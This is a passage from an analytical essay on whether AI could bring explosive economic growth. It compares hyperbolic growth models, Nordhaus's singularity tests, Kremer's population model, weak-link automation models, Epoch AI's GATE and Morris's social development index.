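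These figures also extend the test of Roodman's model beyond 2019. On the smooth path that his equation implies, world output would be about three-quarters larger in 2026 than in 2019. It has grown by only a little over a fifth, and the pandemic explains only a small part of the gap. The model allows for such large shocks that one miss of this size would be unremarkable, but this miss follows four low results in a row that Roodman found from 1990 onward.

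So far AI has affected growth mainly through spending on data centres. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model to simulate the American economy with and without the AI boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. About 1 point of that went on imports, which add nothing to American output, so the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. The accompanying rise in share prices made households richer and more willing to spend, and including this brings the effect to 0.6%. These effects on the level of GDP built up over about two years, so the effect on yearly growth is smaller.

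The imported equipment does count towards GWP, because some country produced it. The United States produces roughly a quarter of world output, so its extra spending is about a third of one per cent of GWP, less whatever other spending it displaced.

An investment boom can raise output for a few years, but sustained acceleration would require faster productivity growth. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour worked in American businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. A single quarter is a poor guide, though, and the bureau first estimated this one at 3.6%. Over the whole year, productivity rose by 2.4%. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019 and about equal to its average of 2.2% since 1947.

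AI probably did not cause much of the recovery. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, four Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) judge that AI's effect on total productivity has been small so far, and that most of the recent improvement began before generative AI spread. They still expect large and persistent effects later. Furman sees signs of a small contribution already, but calls them debatable.

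The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity in the information sector has grown much faster since generative AI arrived than it usually does, and much faster than in the rest of the economy. The stepwise view of history predicts that a small sector will pull ahead like this before a jump. But a small sector also pulled ahead in earlier computing booms, and no jump followed.

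Official forecasts of AI's future effect are modest by the standards of this literature. In *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026), published in January, the IMF wrote that AI could raise world output by 0.3% that year. By October, the IMF had modelled a case in which AI investment pays off unusually well. World output in that case would be 0.6% larger by 2029 than in the main forecast, according to *China Securities Journal* (2026).

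The World Bank's most optimistic scenario assumes that the whole world matches the best decade of productivity growth any economy has had, 2.7% a year instead of 0.8%. World growth in the 2030s would then exceed the 3.6% of the 2000s and be the fastest since the 1970s. That is still far below explosive growth of 30%, and well below the 7% that Roodman's equation gives for 2019.

### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

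Economists who look only at total output could miss an approaching explosion, because other signs might appear earlier. In the article that contains the inverted U, published in its final form in 2021, Nordhaus asks what those signs would be. The results below come from the 2017 manuscript, whose data end between 2012 and 2015.

In Nordhaus's model, businesses produce with labour and "information capital", such as computers and software, which improves rapidly. Growth depends on how easily businesses can replace one with the other, measured by the elasticity of substitution. If it is below 1, labour becomes a bottleneck, and better computers eventually make no difference to growth. If it is above 1, businesses shift a growing share of their spending to information capital as it gets cheaper. Because the economy produces this capital, more output leads to more capital, which leads to still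 more output, and growth speeds up.

Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed number of workers, information capital that improves by 10% a year, and an elasticity of substitution of 1.25. After about 70 years, growth exceeded the range of his chart. It passed 20% a year, his threshold for a singularity, at about the time capital's share of national income passed 80%. That share began rising decades earlier, so economists could use it as a warning. He applied six tests to American data.

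| Sign to look for | Result | Time left, by extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution above 1 | Ambiguous, close to 1 | – |
| Productivity growth rising | Absent | – |
| Capital's share of income rising | Present | about 100 years |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Absent | – |
| Information capital rising as a share of all capital | Present | more than 100 years |
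| Unmeasured gains appearing as faster productivity growth outside computing | Absent | – |

The last test answers the objection that official statistics miss the benefits of digital technology. If computers were improving much faster than the statistics show, industries that use them would seem to produce more and more from the same inputs. Nordhaus found no broad sign of this.

He also tested whether consumers were shifting their spending towards the goods whose prices fell fastest, using 89 categories of American spending from 1929. On the whole they were shifting away from those goods, which slowed the growth of total consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

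Hanson read the results as a clear failure for the model. He wrote in *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, that the best estimates reject four of the model's six predictions. This slightly overstates the result, because Nordhaus classes one of those four as ambiguous in his manuscript.

Several of the tests can be repeated with newer figures. Workers received 52.7% of business output in the third quarter of 2026, according to BLS, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Nordhaus counts the rest as capital's share, which makes it 47.3%. He estimated that this share had been rising by 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000. At that pace it would reach 80% around 2096, close to the 2100 he calculated a decade earlier. If it rose by one percentage point a year, it would reach 80% around 2059.

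Information capital is also becoming more important. Furman puts spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment at about 2.5% of GDP, while other private investment has fallen to 16.1% of GDP, so information equipment makes up around 13% of private investment even without software. Productivity growth has picked up since 2019, but only to its long-run average, so the productivity test is less negative than it was. The last test still looks negative in at least one large sector, manufacturing, where productivity has grown by just 0.3% a year since 2019.

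The signs have therefore strengthened a little since Nordhaus wrote, but the dates are much less informative. Capital's share can rise because of higher profits, housing or measurement errors, and Nordhaus grants that economists don't understand the recent rise well. His dates also assume that the share keeps rising in a straight line. The elasticity of substitution needn't stay constant, as he points out, and AI that could do most jobs would presumably raise it sharply. In his example, cutting an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but cutting it from one to none makes output per pilot infinite. If automation works like that in much of the economy, the indicators could look ordinary until shortly before the change.

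### More researchers for the same growth

Steady growth has required a rapidly growing research effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) measures research productivity as the growth rate that a given number of researchers achieves. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Growth continued at about 35% a year for decades, but by the time of the study, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of more than 18.

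For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and his co-authors found that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth in total factor productivity had fallen. On their measure, research productivity had halved about every 13 years, so the country would have to double its research effort that often to keep growth constant. The steady growth of American income therefore doesn't show that growth would continue without ever more research.

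In *Additive Growth* (2022), Thomas Philippon found that total factor productivity rises by roughly the same amount each year, rather than by the same percentage. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2% in the first year but by only 1% a year once it reaches 200. In the growth equation, constant additions correspond to a B of −1, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Philippon also found occasional breaks after which the yearly amount is larger, including one in the United States around 1930 that he connected with electricity and the combustion engine. These breaks make his account resemble Garfinkel's single step and Hanson's growth modes.

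Measuring growth this way makes the recent slowdown look normal, because the percentage rate has to fall as the level rises. The problem that Bloom and his co-authors found remains, because if 23 times as many researchers add the same amount each year, each adds a twenty-third as much. Constant additions would also make percentage growth fall, but American productivity growth has risen since 2019. Seven years is a short test, though, and the figures are for output per hour, which also depends on investment.

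### The starting year largely decides the forecast

The table is a deliberately simple application of the growth equation to world output from three starting years. Each row gives the B that links growth in an early period to growth from 2010 to 2019. The calculation then assumes that the economy is growing by 3.5%, as it did in 2025.

| Data begin in | Growth in the early period | B | Formula reaches infinity |
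|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 0.04% a year (to 1 CE) | 0.52 | about 2080 |
| 1870 | 2.1% a year (to 1913) | 0.14 | about 2230 |
| 1950 | 4.6% a year (to 1960) | −0.12 | never |

All three rows use the same equation and the same recent data. Starting in 10,000 BCE gives a value of B close to Roodman's and a singularity this century. Starting in 1870 moves the date by 150 years, and starting in 1950 gives no singularity. The choice of quantity matters too, since using American output per person since 1870 would give a B of about zero.

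Much smaller changes in the start date can make a large difference. Nielsen (2015), in *The Insecure Future of the World Economic Growth*, fitted World Bank data from 1960 to 2014 and found growth settling at about 2.5% a year, which would make world output $546 trillion in 2100, in 2005 dollars. With straight lines fitted only to the data from 1980 onwards, output either peaks at $380 trillion in 2158 or levels off at $216 trillion. Part of the difference comes from changing the shape of the fitted curve. Nielsen thought the forecast from 1960 was more realistic because it used all the available growth rates, but the same reasoning would equally support starting in 1870 or 10,000 BCE.

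AI Impacts considered it unclear whether forecasters should rely on the very long acceleration or the recent stagnation. The period since 1870 is barely more than 1% of the years since 10,000 BCE, so it could easily be a pause in the acceleration. Christiano preferred to count doublings of output instead. The world economy has doubled about six times since 1870, which is almost 40% of its doublings since 10,000 BCE.

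Earlier pauses in the acceleration of growth look much shorter when measured in doublings of world output instead of years. According to McEvedy and Jones's population figures and Maddison's incomes, output rose by only about half between 1 and 1000 CE, which is less than one doubling. Since 1960, it has doubled three times without growth accelerating. Someone who knew nothing about AI should therefore expect growth over the next few decades to resemble growth over the last few.

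That expectation is much less reliable for the rest of the century. In Hanson's estimates, hunting lasted about nine doublings and farming nearly eight before a faster-growing era replaced them. Six doublings since 1870 are too few to show that the present era is permanent. They also came while the number of researchers was growing far faster than the population, and that cannot continue forever unless something other than people does the research.

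## Why growth might speed up, why it stopped, and what AI could change

We can trust a growth curve more if we know what mechanism produces it, because we can then tell when the curve should stop fitting. The usual explanation for the long acceleration is that more people have more ideas, and better ideas let the same land feed more people. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) turned this explanation into a model and tested it.

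### Kremer's model in three steps

Any number of farmers can use a plough's design at the same time, even though only one can use the plough itself. Inventing something therefore takes the same effort whether a thousand people use it or a billion. A larger population has more potential inventors, and everyone can benefit from each invention.

Kremer combined this with Thomas Malthus's argument that population grows until food runs short:

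1. Output is A · p^α, where A is the level of technology and p is the number of people. The amount of land is fixed, so α is below 1 and each extra worker adds less than the one before.
2. Population rises when income per person is above subsistence and falls when it is below. If α is two-thirds, the population the land can support is proportional to A³, so a 1% improvement in technology eventually means about 3% more people.
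3. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to p.

Population therefore grows three times as fast as technology, and technology grows faster when there are more people. If the population doubles, so does its growth rate. This is the growth equation with B = 1, the value von Foerster and colleagues had found without using economic theory.

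Kremer rejected the alternative explanation that technology accelerated by itself and population followed. For that to match the historical record, each doubling of technology would have to make technological progress eight times as fast, but technology doubled in the decades after the Second World War without any such acceleration.

Ideas cross borders, so the model doesn't imply that populous countries grow fastest. Kremer points out that Belgium is rich because it can use technology from everywhere, including places with far more inventors. Testing the model on separate regions requires places that ideas from elsewhere couldn't reach.

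### The regions that rising seas cut off

Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. If the model is right, the regions with the most land, and so the most people at the start, should have had the best technology by the time Columbus sailed.

The ranking of regions by technology in 1500 matches the prediction. The Old World came first, followed by the Americas, with their cities, farming and elaborate calendars, and then mainland Australia, where people lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians had no boomerangs or spear-throwers, could not make fire, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude* describes their isolation as the longest in human history. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about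 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

If population had no effect on technology, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling in this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included. Kremer also chose the model's constant to match the Old World, then calculated the population density the model predicted for each inhabited region.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² in 1500 | Model's prediction |
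|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (matched) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The numbers fit less well than the ranking. The model gives the Americas less than a sixth of their actual density. To match the Old World, Kremer needed a constant about six times as large as the one he estimated from world population. With that constant, the Old World's population would have been growing by 1.4% a year in 1500 and would have become infinite around 1573. World population actually grew by about 0.25% a year in the sixteenth century. Kremer thinks poor estimates for 10,000 BCE may partly explain the poor fit. If he starts with ten million people and treats sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region, the predicted density for the Americas rises to about 0.2.

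The odds of 1 in 120 also make the evidence sound stronger than it is. There are only five cases, and Kremer knew their outcomes. Larger landmasses tend to have more climates and more plants and animals worth domesticating, which would produce the same ranking even if the number of inventors made no difference. Davidson, in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, counts the test as evidence for the mechanism but leaves open whether something else explains the ranking better.

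### How much acceleration the theory predicts

In Kremer's simple model, an inventor's work raises technology by the same percentage however advanced it already is. The growth economist Charles Jones proposed a more general version, in which yearly progress is proportional to p · A^φ. The exponent φ describes how existing technology affects further progress. If φ is 1, this is Kremer's model. If φ is 0, each inventor adds a fixed amount. If φ is −2, an inventor adds a quarter as much once technology has doubled.

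Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that estimating one key parameter from newer data may remove the acceleration from Kremer's model. The obvious candidate is φ, which Kremer estimated at 0.4. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, set it to −2, based on work by Bloom and his co-authors on falling research productivity. The table shows how this changes B, which in this version of the model equals 1 − m(1 − φ), where m is landowners' share of income.

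| φ | B if land earns a third of income | B if land earns a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| −2 | 0 | 0.7 |

With the newer estimate, B is zero and population grows exponentially if land's share is one third, but most of the acceleration remains if the share is one tenth. Kremer called one third a generous estimate, so Garfinkel's point weakens the theory without refuting it. A φ estimated from modern American research may also have little bearing on how hard it was to improve a plough in the Bronze Age. But this uncertainty also means that we can't use the theory to determine B, which the ancient population data don't settle either.

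After some reading on the history of agriculture, Garfinkel also thinks the model overestimates how much premodern growth came from innovation. If population rose partly because farmers moved onto new land, for example, that growth is weaker evidence of a feedback loop between population and ideas.

### Technology from outside, or from the economy itself

Most models economists use for present-day growth have no such loop. In Robert Solow's model from the 1950s, the economy invests part of its output in machines and buildings, but the number of workers and the level of technology grow at fixed rates set outside the model. Investment alone can't keep growth going, because for a given number of workers, each extra machine adds less output than the last. Growth therefore settles at a constant rate that depends on how fast technology and the workforce grow.

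Solow's model fits the steady growth of American income since 1870. But, as Roodman points out, it produces constant growth by assuming constant technological progress, which implies that a society's wealth has no effect on how much it invents. From the 1980s, Paul Romer and others built models in which output feeds back into technology, because richer societies spend more on research. Output in these models can become infinite in finite time, and Solow made fun of the idea that a quantity "will exceed any stated bound before Christmas".

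Roodman uses an example to show where the acceleration comes from. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to add one unit to each input. Doubling the workers, machines and skills is like building a second copy of the economy, which doubles output. Doubling technology lets the same workers, machines and skills produce twice as much, so output doubles again, to 4. In the next generation, the economy can invest four times as much, so it adds four units to each input, taking each from 2 to 6. Inputs have tripled, so output grows ninefold (3 × 3), to 36.

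The table continues the example for one more generation and compares it with an economy in which technology never improves.

| Generation | Units of each input | Output | Output with technology fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Second | 6 | 36 | 4 |
| Third | 42 | 1,764 | 8 |

Without better technology, output only doubles each generation. The example exaggerates the acceleration because it assumes ideas never get harder to find. It also assumes more output always leads to more workers, which stopped being true.

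### Why richer people ended the acceleration

Kremer expected the acceleration to end because rising incomes would eventually lead people to have fewer children. His simple model assumes that population catches up with technology immediately, but people take years to raise children. As technology improves faster, population falls behind and income per person rises. In poor societies, higher incomes mean more surviving children, but above some level of income people have fewer children, because their time is worth more and they spend longer in education.

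In rich countries, birth rates began to fall around 1880, and growth in income per person levelled off soon afterwards. World output kept accelerating until about 1960, presumably because many poorer countries went through these changes later. Since then, higher output has mostly made people richer and better educated rather than increasing their number. Machines have replaced much human labour, but until recently they could not replace the people who invent things.

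This explains why growth stopped accelerating, but not why it stayed roughly constant. In Jones's version of the model, technology eventually grows at 1/(1 − φ) times the growth rate of research effort, or a third of that rate if φ is −2. American research effort has grown by about 4% a year since the 1930s, which implies productivity growth of about 1.3% a year, close to the actual rate. If research effort grew by only 1% a year, productivity growth would fall to about 0.3%, and if research effort stopped growing, productivity growth would fall towards zero.

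Davidson gives models of this kind about a 75% chance of being the right explanation for recent growth, so he expects growth to slow this century unless AI changes the trend. He also found that most theories of permanently constant growth need some parameter to have an exact value. In the growth equation, B has to be exactly 0, because growth explodes if B is slightly higher and dies away if it is slightly lower. The steady growth of the last 150 years may therefore be temporary, although the theory doesn't establish what would follow it.

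Another possible reason for the break, besides falling birth rates, is that ideas became much harder to find in the twentieth century. Davidson thinks this is less likely to be the main cause, because in several models growth would have kept accelerating despite harder research if more output had still led to more people. His argument depends on those models being right, and he remains uncertain. He also notes that most papers on very long-run growth, like Garfinkel, describe the industrial revolution as a structural change in the economy. If that view is correct, there may never have been a strong feedback loop for AI to restore.

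### What changes if workers can be copied

AI could make higher output lead to more workers again. Davidson imagines that Google announces robots that can do anything a human worker can, at lower cost. The workforce would then include both humans and robots, and companies could use their earnings to build more robots. Raising and educating a human researcher takes more than twenty years, while a company can copy a trained AI system as soon as it has the chips and electricity to run it.

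Solow's model gives much the same result if machines can do all the work, because a fixed number of people then no longer limits what extra machines can produce. Output becomes A · K, where A is the level of technology and K is the stock of machines. If the economy reinvests a share s of its output, the stock grows at a rate of s · A, before wear and tear. Each improvement in technology then raises the growth rate permanently, and doubling A doubles it. If research gets harder, improvements take longer to arrive, but growth still accelerates as long as they keep coming.

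Partial automation has a much weaker effect. In a 2019 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only for a while. Lasting acceleration requires either a steady stream of newly automated tasks or full automation. Charles Jones and Tonetti add that explosive growth is possible in that model if AI takes over producing both goods and ideas.

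Davidson gave a probability above 30% to sufficiently advanced AI arriving in time for explosive growth this century, and above one third to explosive growth if it does. Multiplying the two gives a chance of explosive growth above 10%. His best guess, about 30%, is higher because both figures are minimums. The first figure most needs updating, because it dates from 2021 and is based on evidence about AI rather than economic history. The second depends on how much the remaining obstacles would limit growth.

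### Weak links

Computers have already improved enormously without speeding up growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's observation that an ordinary desktop has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. American growth stayed at about 2% a year over that period.

Jones's explanation is that production has weak links, tasks that are essential and hard to replace. The *Challenger* space shuttle had thousands of working parts, but one failed seal destroyed it. Research has weak links too. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example that computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that AI must take over the vast majority of weak links before growth accelerates much.

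Jones and Tonetti calculate how much output would rise if AI became infinitely good at some tasks and everything else stayed the same. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti set it to 0.3, so more of one task can hardly make up for less of another. The table applies their formula to software (about 2% of American GDP), half of all paid work (about a third of GDP), and 95% of the economy.

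| Elasticity σ | Software (2%) | Half of paid work (33%) | Nearly everything (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01 times | 1.2 times | 3.6 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times | 20 times |
| 0.6 | 1.03 times | 1.8 times | about 90 times |
| 0.75 | 1.06 times | 3.4 times | 8,000 times |

On this account, if σ is 0.3, even infinitely productive AI in a third of the economy would raise output by less than a fifth. Spread over ten years, that gain would add less than two percentage points to annual growth. If it came within two years, it would add about nine points during that period, so the speed of automation matters as much as its extent. When AI takes over nearly everything, the result depends overwhelmingly on σ, which economists can only estimate from an economy where people still do most of the work.

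Jones and Tonetti then simulate two futures. In the first, AI continues the pattern of automation in American business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% a year by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would have been with constant growth. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

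The fast scenario begins in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate, so like Roodman's model it starts from growth that hasn't happened. For the slow scenario, a small measurement error could completely change the long-run result. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the loop between automation and ideas in one number. Growth explodes if that number is above 1 and eventually settles down if it is below 1. In the slow scenario it is 0.95, and growth would eventually settle at 19% a year, though only after a very long time. At 0.90, growth would settle at 9%.

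The measurements are also rough. To measure how much work machines had taken over, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when firms had automated them. From this they conclude that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers at the tasks they do. If automation had proceeded at half the pace ChatGPT estimated, that minimum would fall to 0.1 points.

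Their draft warns that its numbers may change, and the numbers do seem to have changed. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), written a few months later, gives growth in the fastest scenario as 13% by 2040. Its author still considers this too slow and expects at least 30% by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner. Coey argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) that disagreement about weak links is the main reason economists and AI researchers forecast such different growth.

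### A model that starts from computing power

The research group Epoch AI tried to include both the economics and the engineering in its model *GATE* (2025), which has three parts. In the first, investment in chips and research produces computing power, with an allowance for better algorithms. In the second, more computing power lets AI do a larger share of all work tasks. The third calculates the resulting output, part of which the economy invests in more computing power.

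Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that world growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and that it reaches 30% when AI can do about 50–70%. They then add three factors that slow growth: AI developers capture only part of the benefits of their research, investors are unsure how much AI will be able to do, and workers can't move to other tasks when AI replaces them. With all three, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive at around full automation.

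*GATE* also has weak links, but it treats tasks as easier to substitute for one another, with an elasticity of about 0.6. As the table shows, this makes little difference for software but an enormous one for the whole economy. The model assumes that AI needs no robots or other equipment to replace people, even in physical work. This probably matters a lot, since many of the weak links that worry Jones and Tonetti, such as rewiring a house or looking after a confused patient at night, involve being physically present.

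Taken literally, the model's predictions have already failed. With its standard settings, it predicts that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027, while the IMF expects 3.4%. It also implies that investing $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output, would be worthwhile. Potlogea and Ho consider the growth figure extremely unlikely and can't fully explain why actual investment is so much lower. They suspect that the world is investing too little in AI, but grant that investors may see something important that the model leaves out. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* advises readers to treat the results as a description of how the forces interact, not as precise predictions.

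Potlogea and Ho conclude only that nobody should be confident that explosive growth is either impossible or certain. Their simulations support this by showing that ordinary economic assumptions can produce explosive growth, and that several plausible constraints don't prevent it. But the simulations don't show that the model includes the constraints that matter most.

### Other limits, and where the dates come from

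Even full automation would leave physical limits. Companies would still have to mine materials, build power stations and wait for experimental results, and governments might restrict what AI may do. Davidson replies that China has grown by 10% a year, that some businesses grow by 30%, and that populations of living things can grow faster still. But these examples only show that part of a larger system can grow this fast, when it can draw workers, materials or food from the rest of that system. The world economy has no such outside supply. Davidson thought it less than 50% likely that a bottleneck would prevent 30% growth, but said he had spent very little time on the question.

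The theory therefore suggests that if AI can replace human workers, including researchers, in nearly all essential tasks, growth is likely to accelerate, possibly by a great deal. The case for this is reasonably strong because models of the distant past and economists' models of the modern economy both support it. Even if Kremer were wrong about prehistory, Solow's model would give the same result once machines could do all the work.

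But the theory does not determine when AI will be able to do this. In *GATE*, the date depends on an assumption about how much computing power full automation requires. In Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario, it depends on the assumption that the whole economy will start to improve like the computer industry. Neither assumption comes from the long record of population and output, so a better estimate of the population in 1 CE would not change either.

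## Development scores and lists of turning points

Population and output are real quantities, even where the figures for them are guesses. Some forecasters want to track something broader that nobody can count directly, such as a society's overall capability or the pace of change. They first have to build a measure, so their projections may reflect how they built it as much as what happened in history.

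### Morris's social development index

The archaeologist and historian Ian Morris built his index to settle an argument about why the West came to dominate the world. Some scholars think the West's advantages go back thousands of years, and others think it pulled ahead by luck in the past few centuries. In *Social Development*, Morris (2010) set out to measure which region was ahead at each date. He defines social development as a group's ability to master its surroundings and "get things done".

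He defines the West as every society descended from the first farmers of south-west Asia, and the East as every society descended from those of the Yellow and Yangzi river valleys. At each date he scores only the most developed part of each region, so the Western score is for Egypt in 3000 BCE, the central Mediterranean in 1 CE and the United States in 2000.

Morris scores four traits: energy use per person, the size of the largest city (as a measure of organisation), the capacity to make war, and information technology, which combines literacy with the means of storing and sending information. For each trait, the region with the higher value in 2000 gets 250 points, and he scales all other values to that.

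Morris gives Tokyo, the largest city in 2000, 250 points for its 26.7 million people, so one point stands for 106,800 people. Rome had about a million people in 1 CE, which gives the West 9.36 points. Americans in 2000 used about 230,000 kilocalories a day each, counting fuel as well as food. The Roman figure of about 31,000 earns 33.78 points. Morris adds 0.12 for war-making and 0.04 for information, for a total of 43.30.

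| Date | West | East |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 BCE | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 1 CE | 43.3 | 34.2 |
| 700 | 28.5 | 38.9 |
| 1200 | 31.3 | 42.7 |
| 1800 | 50.6 | 49.8 |
| 1900 | 170.2 | 71.1 |
| 2000 | 906.4 | 564.8 |

On these scores the East led from 541 to 1773, and the West led for nearly all the rest of the time since the ice age.

### How the East overtakes the West in 2103

Morris then asked what would happen if development kept rising as it had in the twentieth century. In *The Measure of Civilization*, a talk about his book of the same name, Morris (2013) says the East would catch up in 2103, when both regions would have roughly 5,000 points. He joked that this was a perfect prediction because it is precise and he will be dead before anyone can check it.

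He calls the projection linear, but it cannot be a straight line in the ordinary sense. In his tables, the West gained 736 points in the twentieth century and the East 494. If both kept adding points at that pace, the gap would keep widening, and the West would have only about 1,640 points in 2100.

Constant percentage growth fits much better. The West's score rose 5.3-fold over the century, or 1.7% a year, and the East's rose 7.9-fold, or 2.1% a year. At those rates the West would have about 5,070 points in 2103 and the East about 4,780. Morris also says the projection implies cities of 140 million people by 2100, which is close to the 142 million you get by multiplying Tokyo's 26.7 million by 5.3. He almost certainly extended the percentage rates, which give straight lines on the logarithmic graphs he often uses, so the projection is exponential rather than hyperbolic.

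With the scores in Morris's tables, the lines cross in 2118, fifteen years later than his date. The difference matters mainly because it shows how sensitive the date is. The crossing depends on a gap of only 0.4 percentage points between two growth rates. If the East's score for 1900 were 10% lower, the date would be 2094, and if it were 10% higher, 2155. He accepts that his scores may be wrong by that much.

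### Transformation or collapse

Morris is more interested in how high the lines go than in when they cross. The West's score rose by about 900 points between the ice age and 2000, so a rise of another 4,000 points in a century would be more than four times as large. He expects this to transform what it means to be human. *The Shape of History* (Parry, 2013), a profile of Morris, reports that he links the idea to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's "Singularity", a merger of human and machine intelligence.

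Morris sees collapse as the alternative to transformation. He finds the same five forces in every great fall in his scores: mass migration, epidemics, state failure, the breakdown of long-distance trade (with famine), and climate change. After Rome's peak, the West's score fell by a third and did not recover until the eighteenth century. He thinks a modern collapse could be far worse, because the world now shares one economy and some states have nuclear weapons. So he describes the twenty-first century as a race between transformation and catastrophe, while power shifts to the East.

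The comparison with the ice age is less striking than it sounds, because the twentieth century saw a similar jump. The West gained 166 points between 14,000 BCE and 1900, then 736 in the next century, which is also more than four times as much. Someone in 1900 who foresaw that growth could have made the same argument as Morris. The twentieth century brought two world wars and enormous changes in how people live, but neither the end of humanity as people knew it nor a general collapse. The next fivefold rise might be different, but the reason would have to come from outside the index. Morris bases his case for taking collapse seriously on such outside evidence, namely his study of earlier collapses and the existence of nuclear weapons.

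Morris doesn't treat the projection as a firm forecast. He later said on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours that there is every reason to think the future won't simply continue the recent trend. When an audience member at his 2013 talk doubted that big cities would remain a sign of good organisation, he agreed that indexes like his might stop being relevant just as people were starting to build them. He also said he was confident that the future would be richer and safer.

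### A few traits decide the total

Morris gives the four traits the same maximum score because he had no particular reason to favour any of them, but in practice their weights are very unequal. Pomeranz (2011), in *How Big Should Historians Think?*, points out that neither region earns a single point for war-making or for information around 1770. Energy provides 75–90% of most totals before the industrial revolution.

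As a result, small differences in energy use outweigh huge changes in everything else. In 1800 the West used about 6% more energy per person than the East, which was worth two points. That is more than four times what the West gained in war-making between 3000 BCE, before chariots and iron weapons, and the age of Napoleon. The city scores also, oddly, make the West slightly less organised in 1800 than under Rome. Pomeranz would have preferred to use the share of people living in towns, which clearly rose.

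In the twentieth century, by contrast, war-making and information account for two-thirds of the West's gain in development score. Peter (2015), reviewing Morris's book in *The Measure of Civilization* on the blog Bayesian Investor, expects that fairly soon they will be the only traits that matter.

The projection depends heavily on what is assumed to continue at its twentieth-century pace. The table varies only that assumption, using Morris's scores for 1900 and 2000 throughout.

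| What continues | East overtakes West | West's score in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Points added to the total | never | about 1,640 |
| Percentage growth of the total | 2118 | about 4,800 |
| Percentage growth of energy use, taken alone | never | about 620 |
| Percentage growth of each trait, then added up | about 2036 | about 33,000 |

The method in the last row is at least as reasonable as Morris's, because he estimated the traits themselves. It gives a much earlier date mainly because the East's information score rose 630-fold, from 0.3 to 189. The 0.3 is a judgement about Japan in 1900. Morris gave the country 30 points for literacy and multiplied them by 0.01 because its technology was still largely pre-electrical. With a multiplier of 0.02, the score would have risen 315-fold.

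Many of the older scores are no more certain. For information technology in China, Morris entered 0.02 for every date from 600 BCE to 1000 CE "in the absence of any good reason to do otherwise", although he is sure that literacy rose and fell in that time. The guess hardly changes totals of 20 or 40 points, but nobody can use these figures to measure how fast information technology improved before modern times. Currie (2014), in *Developing Scales of Development*, adds that Morris set some scores by comparing the two regions directly, for instance by ranking Ming China's armies below those of the Habsburgs and Ottomans. As a result, the index partly assumes the regional differences it is supposed to measure.

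Pomeranz also doubts that any single scale can cover the whole period. An index works only if ten points mean roughly the same thing throughout. He told Parry that the difference between a fifteenth-century cannon and an eighteenth-century one was hugely important at the time but vanishes on a scale that also has to fit the American nuclear arsenal. If he is right, it is unclear what 5,000 points would mean.

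### What Morris's replies can defend

Morris argues that numbers make history more explicit, because critics can see each judgement and replace it. He doesn't claim that they make it more objective. He assumes that his scores are wrong and asks whether they are wrong enough to change the overall pattern.

Morris tested his scores by raising all the Western ones by 10% and lowering all the Eastern ones by 10%, then doing the reverse. In both cases the West still led for most of the period and the East still led for a long spell. Changes of 20% overturn the pattern, but they imply that Rome was almost as developed as Japan was in 1900, which he considers impossible. He also shows that energy use alone produces much the same history as all four traits. Currie, who broadly supports the project, finds a similar pattern in city sizes alone. He notes that the pattern also holds if one takes logarithms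 of the scores before adding them, which reduces the dominance of energy.

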